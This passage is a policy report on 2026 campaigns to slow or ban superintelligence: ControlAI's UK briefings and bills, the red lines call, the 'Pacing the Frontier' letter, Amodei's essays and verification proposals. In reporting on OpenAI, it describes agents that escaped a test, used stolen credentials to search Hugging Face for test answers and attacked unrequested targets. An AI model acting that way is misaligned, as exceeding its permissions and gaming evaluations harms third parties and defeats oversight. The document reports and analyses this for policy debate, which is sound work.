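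A better test came in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to back a ban on superintelligence and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in May. If most of the letter's signatories were among them, many of those supporters had taken their earlier signatures seriously enough to go further.

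It is harder to tell how many legislators changed their minds because of the briefings. Some supporters already knew the subject well. Viscount Camrose had been minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones had chaired a Lords inquiry into AI years before ControlAI existed. Legislators who agree to meet an unknown group about human extinction are likely to be more curious or worried than those who ignore the email, so the 48.5% rate is a poor guide to the rest of parliament. ControlAI could find out more by inviting a random half of the uncommitted MPs first and comparing what the two halves say and sign some months later.

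### What ControlAI says it learned

When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they warned that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word, and over 100 legislators signed. Its staff conclude that a campaign should not drop its central message because of a few discouraging reactions. However, a milder text might have attracted more signatures.

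The staff also found that meetings with Conservative and Labour members differed less than they had expected. Party mattered less than other things, such as a background in computing or experience of problems that countries must solve together. They learned to suggest a next step early, after one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what a single legislator could do. They advise campaigners to take the time for coffee, because someone who rushes through talking points looks like a salesman.

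ControlAI also makes the larger claim that support spread faster after the first 40 to 50 signatures. This is plausible because legislators trust colleagues more than strangers, and they face less ridicule for joining a long list of names than a short one.

Growth in support sped up only slightly, if at all. ControlAI had just over 100 supporters in February 2026 and 125 in early May, a gain of about eight a month, compared with six or seven a month before that. Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, still wrote of "over 125 parliamentarians" in July, as did Ahmed at the end of the month. That looks more like a pause than a chain reaction, although the number may have been out of date and the staff may have turned to other work. The best evidence for a chain reaction is that about a third of supporters seem to have signed without a briefing, since colleagues may have persuaded them.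 A dated list of signatures would show whether the pace changed at 40 or 50 supporters.

### Debates in the House of Lords

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. On 8 January, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax asked how the government would keep advanced AI under control, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes parliamentary records. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who said he was "no Luddite", opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support. One peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international ban (Westminster Brief).

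On 3 February, Berger asked ministers when they expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament. The answer committed the government to nothing, but it put the possibility on the official record.

Others besides ControlAI also influenced these debates. In his question, Fairfax quoted a warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". In December 2025, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed had opened a Commons debate on AI safety with help from another campaign group, PauseAI.

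### The shutdown amendment

On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel and other MPs tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, sponsored it. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of widespread disruption to infrastructure, grave damage to national security or severe harm to human life. It would also have required the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could have given superintelligence its first legal definition.

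In early September, peers called for a similar "kill switch" (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). The government refused about a week later, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use or build it (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, quoting the BBC). That is a good objection for models running abroad, but a weaker one when the dangerous system runs in a British data centre, which is the case the amendment mainly addressed.

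Ministers then proposed their own AI amendment to the same cyber bill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the Commons on 12 October that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to manage AI's risks. Narayan announced a specialist team for serious incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how to use the bill. A week later the government tabled the amendment to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

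The new clause would reach further than that summary suggests. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, describes powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests. An AI developer could come under the law if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

Sobel's amendment may have shown ministers that the cyber bill could include rules on AI. But the government's version contains different powers. It also came three months after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, and that incident explains the timing at least as well as the amendment does.

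### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced a much more ambitious measure on 8 September. ControlAI had drafted it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The measure would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain, with fines or prison for offenders. The government would monitor and restrict the technologies that lead to superintelligence, and would have to seek a worldwide ban.

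Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition, under which a system would count as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. No developer could safely test a finished system for that ability. In practice, the ban would therefore depend mostly on the restrictions on earlier technologies, and officials would have to decide which ordinary AI research came too close to superintelligence.

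The government declined to support the bill on the day Sobel presented it, though it was "exploring" narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill still got attention, but that week MPs were also asking Burnham about a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10% (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

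### Why private members' bills rarely pass

An MP who is not a minister can propose a law, but the government controls most of the debating time. The Commons sets aside a limited number of Fridays for these private members' bills, taking them in the order listed and stopping at 2.30 pm. MPs who win places in an annual ballot have priority, and Parallel Parliament notes that often only their bills get the chance to progress.

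Sobel instead used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP a short speech to introduce a bill but no priority afterwards. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed the bill twelfth of 28 for second reading, the first full debate, on 13 November. Five of the eleven bills ahead of it belonged to one Conservative MP.

A bill that the House doesn't reach by the end of the day can still advance, but a single MP can stop it by shouting "Object". On 4 July 2025, MPs blocked one bill after another this way, including measures on ticket sales and peat, as Parallel Parliament (2025) records. Opponents can also keep talking until time runs out, and cutting a debate short takes the votes of at least 100 MPs. ControlAI had fewer than 50 supporters in the Commons in May.

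Campaigners know all this. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that such bills are often a way to raise awareness. A bill also forces ministers to state a position and gives a later government a draft to work from.

### The prospects of a British AI law

Labour had promised binding regulation but had not introduced a bill for it by July 2026. That month, a minister answered a question about AI legislation by describing a bill on "regulation for growth" (Westminster Brief). Burnham, who had just become prime minister, gave the minister for AI a place at cabinet meetings. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

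By December the government had decided that a British AI bill would have to wait for international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI, and he wants other G20 countries to endorse this in 2027.

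On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a law that would make companies submit advanced models to independent tests. He called it "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The United States and China develop nearly all frontier models, and Reynolds feared that companies would withhold them from Britain if it acted alone (Business Quarter (2026), *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*).

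The fear has some basis. Smith cites GovAI research that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Unlike Britain, the EU has an AI law, so the gap of four percentage points roughly indicates how many more releases a law might delay or block, although other rules also differ. But without a law, companies may not cooperate with testing. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's own testing institute, according to AJ Bell. Reynolds's position also fits poorly with the October clause, which, if Smith describes it correctly, would let ministers demand tests from some of the same companies.

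A general law on frontier AI therefore looks unlikely before the G20 talks end. Narrower powers over AI that essential services depend on have a better chance, because the government proposed them.

ControlAI has trouble reaching the people who make these decisions. It briefed the prime minister's office, but most of its meetings were with legislators outside the government. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. As in Brussels, more meetings don't prove more influence, but the count suggests that 125 signatures carry less weight in a ministry than in a debate.

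### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has since tried the same approach abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, more than three times as many meetings per month of staff time as in Britain. lgonza reports that several hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. The group is also meeting legislators in Germany, but the assessment gives no figures there.

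These numbers show that cold outreach gets meetings in other countries, but the assessment gives no success rate outside Britain, so it is unclear how many of those meetings changed anyone's position.

American legislators have also proposed shutdown powers, but without a known link to ControlAI. In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, prepared a bill that would let the government order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed its agent's attack, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). According to lgonza, Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign began, so he didn't need a briefing to convince him.

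On the five-step scale, ControlAI has reached the official agenda. The evidence for its role is unusually direct, since its staff wrote the bill and helped write the amendment. But supporters proposed both measures, and ministers rejected them. The October clause would be a binding rule if it became law, but nobody has traced it to a briefing.

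## Calls to slow or ban the most advanced AI

ControlAI's bill would ban superintelligence only in Britain, so companies elsewhere could continue developing it. Other campaigns have been broader. In September 2025, scientists and former heads of state asked governments to agree on international "red lines", limits that no developer or user of AI may cross. A month later, a larger and more varied group called for a ban on superintelligence. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a milder request, asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. By December, two presidents, a prime minister and several company heads had publicly supported restraint, but their statements were not legally binding.

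### What each group asked for

| | Red lines call | Superintelligence statement | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 22 September 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
| Request | Governments should agree on red lines for AI and on ways to enforce them | Nobody should develop superintelligence | The US government should support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development |
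| Conditions | Agreement by the end of 2026 | The ban stays until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | None; governments and companies would use the tools only if they needed them |
| Signatories | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | Over 50,000 people | 1,386 employees of AI companies, by a later count |
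| What companies would have to stop at once | Nothing | Work on superintelligence | Nothing |

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which organised the red lines call, did not choose the red lines. Their website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, only gives examples of what governments might forbid, such as armies letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or companies building systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can switch off. Leaving the list open made it easier to recruit people who would have disagreed about its contents. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also signed, although it had not kept its Seoul promise.

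More than 200 people and 50 organisations backed the call at its launch, according to the OECD. The organisers hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026, discuss them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July and open treaty talks by the end of the year. The summit instead produced promises about usage data and languages, and in early December no agreement was close. The organisers say they have been in contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and have held six workshops, where participants repeatedly named the same six dangers, from biological weapons to harm to children. They also count J. D. Vance among the politicians who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his government's refusal to sign even the non-binding Paris statement.

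The Future of Life Institute organised the superintelligence statement. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities among the first signatories, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000 names. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories with very different politics, including Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

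The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped work on the next generation of models. The superintelligence statement covers only systems that nobody has built yet, so people who like today's AI could sign it. But the signatories demanded "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in" without saying who would decide whether either existed. They also did not say how anyone would recognise superintelligence in time to stop it. ControlAI had the same difficulty defining the term in its bill.

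### Why OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

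Unlike the employees who had opposed military contracts that spring, these signatories made no demands of their employers, such as slowing down, cancelling a contract or accepting a rule. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, so OpenAI's endorsement is weak evidence that employees changed the company's mind.

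Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of its AI staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). xAI was absent from the count. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

The wording helped too, because "pace" sounds milder than "pause" or "stop". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research runs out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that version but thought many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop".

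The letter also came a week after OpenAI disclosed the breakout that later drew the European Commission's attention. Nolan reports that two of OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to search Hugging Face's systems for the answers to their cybersecurity test. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own tests. Axios names a second victim, Modal Labs, and reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

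The breach probably widened support for the letter, especially at OpenAI, but it can't fully explain that support. On 4 June, almost seven weeks before the breach was disclosed, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause and revealed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

### The problem of slowing down alone

The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The table illustrates it with invented scores for two companies, A and B. Each cell lists A's score first, and higher scores are better.

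| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing, because racing lets it take B's customers. If B races, A gets nothing by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

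An agreement can change this by penalizing cheating. Suppose a company that races in breach of the agreement loses 2 points when inspectors catch it. If they always do, racing brings A only 2 when B slows and −1 when B races, so slowing is better in both cases. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, the expected penalty is 2*p*. Slowing is then better only if 2*p* is greater than 1, so inspectors must catch more than half of all cheating. With a penalty of 10 points, they would need to catch more than a tenth. An agreement with weak inspection therefore needs very harsh penalties, which governments seldom accept from one another.

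The scores assume that a company gains by winning the race. Some signatories doubt that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". If a company expected to lose control of its own models, its score for racing alone might fall from 4 to 2. It would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did the same, and inspections would mainly reassure each company that the other was slowing down too.

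Companies can't simply make such an agreement among themselves, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back a product. An OpenAI employee who signed the letter mentioned this problem, and Amodei has written that some forms of coordination would need government support. The legal restriction gave the companies another reason to welcome a letter addressed to the US government.

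### Checking that everyone has slowed down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposes embedded evaluators as the main tool for checking on AI companies. An embedded evaluator is an outsider, from an organisation such as METR, who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Regulators already sometimes place supervisors in banks' offices in a similar way. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators and had begun working with them by November.

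| What to check | Possible tool | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a company follows its own safety rules | Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic, by the company's choice |
| How much computing power goes into a training run | Reports to a regulator | EU law requires notice above 10^25 operations; the United States and China have no such arrangement with each other |
| Whether a data centre ran the work its owner declared | Inspectors repeat a sample of the work and compare results | Research |
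| Whether a company is using its newest model to build the next one | Evaluators and records of who used the model | Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait |
| Whether another country is cheating | International inspectors | Nobody has set up such a body |

Frontier AI is easier to inspect than autonomous weapons in one respect. Training a leading model takes data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, while a drone's software can be changed overnight. Inspectors who find the chips still need to know what they are being used for. According to Mowshowitz, MIRI's researchers have found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the operator records enough detail. An inspector could therefore pick part of a declared training run at random, repeat it and look for differences. This would expose a company that lied about how it used its known chips, but it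 would not detect hidden ones.

Embedded evaluators can see much more, including how a company uses its own models. But Chinese and American companies are unlikely to give evaluators from the other country the same access as employees. The organisers of the red lines call suggest an independent body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and think the existing network of national AI safety institutes could do some of the work. They cite as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Those inspectors had physical stockpiles to count, whereas a limit on automated research would also cover what engineers do with software they already have.

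The tools for an agreement inside one country are therefore much closer to ready than the tools for an agreement between rivals.

### From the UN to Shenzhen

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the red lines call in a speech at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025. Two days later, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

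A year later, after a summit in September 2026, the administration announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel does not slow AI development, but it could be valuable even if the dialogue achieves nothing. If an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing need a quick way to learn that nobody ordered the attack.

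On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up as "police yourselves". They had promised the Biden White House much the same in 2023. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?*), though the White House was reportedly considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

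Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. In 2024 the two countries had agreed on a narrower point, that humans and not AI should control nuclear weapons. Though also only a promise, it is the nearest thing to a red line that both have accepted.

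On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so the compact could apply to every country with a leading AI company. But the G20 cannot make law, and it decides by consensus, so any member can hold out for weaker wording, as Russia and the United States did in the talks on autonomous weapons.

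It is uncertain how much of this the employees brought about. They had asked the US government to support an international effort, and within two months the government had opened a dialogue with China. But the dialogue is not known to cover tools for slowing AI, and the breach at Hugging Face had given officials another reason to want a channel for discussing incidents. Altman had also told White House officials in person that AI development might need to slow down. As in Britain in 2023, it is hard to separate the effect of a public letter from that of company heads' private talks with officials.

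### Amodei's two essays

Amodei had signed the employees' letter, and in September he went further, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that a group of agents in the OpenAI breach had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet.

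Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause, but that current models give them plenty to study. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Supporters of the 2023 letter could reply that governments might have used an early pause to write rules and set up inspections, most of which still do not exist.

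Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out what a federal law should contain:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
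- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
- The government could block both the release of a dangerous model and its training or use inside the company.

The waiting period, the most original idea, addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. Amodei accepts that AI companies have long used their models for routine parts of this work, but wants to prevent the extreme case in which models build their successors without human understanding.

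The outline is noticeably tougher than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October. Amodei now wants testers to be licensed, and models to be blocked through an administrative process instead of a court case. He also wrote that states should be free to go further than Congress "in most areas" and that following the law should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Safety advocates had criticised the October draft on these points, so the changes are fairly good evidence that outside critics influenced the company. The evidence is not conclusive, because an essay commits Anthropic to less than a bill would, and the company has not published the final wording.

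Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had supported the September call for a slowdown. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, and Congress had not acted on them by early December.

### How much time the delay buys

With the second essay, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI.

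The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with a mathematical model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) gives the model's median results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous abilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | AI can fully automate AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
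| A 60–90-day wait for each new model, from January 2027 | About 2 months later for AI research, and 3.5–5 months later for white-collar work |

The six-week delay amounts to only a few days because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it. They will start the January run with better methods than they had in November, which will make up most of the lost time. The waits have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, and each delay also holds back later models. Even so, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

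Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm the forecasts. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is a little too low.

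If the estimates are even roughly right, Amodei's proposed waiting period would not gain the year or two he hoped for unless a regulator lengthened it substantially, which his outline allows. Anthropic's own 14-day period is mainly useful as practice, because the company will learn whether its staff can keep a new model out of their research and what it gives up by doing so.

The pretraining delay does not refute the logic of the payoff table either, because Anthropic gave up very little by waiting alone. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

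### Regulatory capture and the race with China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that large companies ask for rules because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the employees' letter, answers a similar charge against it in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He knows other signatories and believes they are sincere, and he suspects that some critics would rather not face the possibility that the danger is real.

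That may well be true, but a sincere person can still propose a rule that helps their employer, so it is more useful to look at which companies each rule would hurt. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the best model, which in late 2026 was probably Anthropic, so it is an odd way to shut out competitors. Licensed testing fits Sacks's charge better because its costs are harder for a small company to bear. California and New York addressed this by exempting companies below a revenue threshold from most duties, and Congress could do the same.

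Many opponents of a slowdown worry that the United States would lose its lead to China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) responds that the lead rests mainly on computing power, and that the United States has about nine times as much of it for AI as China does. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more research, companies can use computing power to do the work of research staff, so an American company that had slowed down could speed up again quickly. Parrack acknowledges that the argument could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls on chips broke down.

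Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones and would have fewer advances to copy or steal. This argument supports a short slowdown better than a long one. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so thinks an agreement with China will eventually be necessary.

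Investors and politicians also have a strong economic reason to resist any lasting slowdown. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI.

### The companies' letter for open-weight models

Days before the employees' letter, AI companies published a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stan points out that the laboratories whose staff wanted a way to slow AI had just backed open models.

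Open-weight models let universities and small companies study and adapt AI without depending on a few suppliers. They also make pacing harder, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and no evaluator can check whether everyone with a copy is observing a 60-day wait. Chinese open-weight models are already close enough to the frontier to worry American officials.

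The two letters are compatible as long as open models stay well behind the best ones, since the employees were concerned with automated research at the frontier. OpenAI tried to keep both commitments by saying it would develop pacing tools with other laboratories and "the open-source community". Keeping both becomes difficult once an open model can do AI research itself. Companies would then have to stop releasing weights at some level of ability, and neither letter specified that level.

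### Those who want AI development to stop

Some campaigners think pacing is far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He wants the driver to stop the car. Lifland would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

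Amodei thinks that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose its benefits. He believes that companies can make the risks very small if they take enough care, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe. Pacing could work if that takes a year or two of research, but if it takes decades, waiting three months between models would only postpone the danger.

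On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The statement had over 1,000 signatories within a week.

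Amodei's general defence, in his second essay, is that a careful company at the front can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. He admits that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that other companies copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low.

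Amodei announced the training delay 12 days after the statement, but it was not clearly a concession to the signatories. He had called for a slowdown in September, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic did not restore the promise whose removal the signatories had criticised, and it can end the delay, or the 14-day experiment, whenever it likes.

On the five-step scale, the superintelligence statement has won attention, and the red lines call has just reached the official agenda, through workshops with diplomats and a UNESCO network studying the idea. "Pacing the Frontier" got further. It led to public promises by OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic has changed its conduct slightly. The connection is easy to document because Amodei borrowed the letter's name for both of his essays. But he had signed the letter, and Anthropic had asked in June for a way to pause, so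 the letter may have added a name and a thousand supporters to a plan the company already had.
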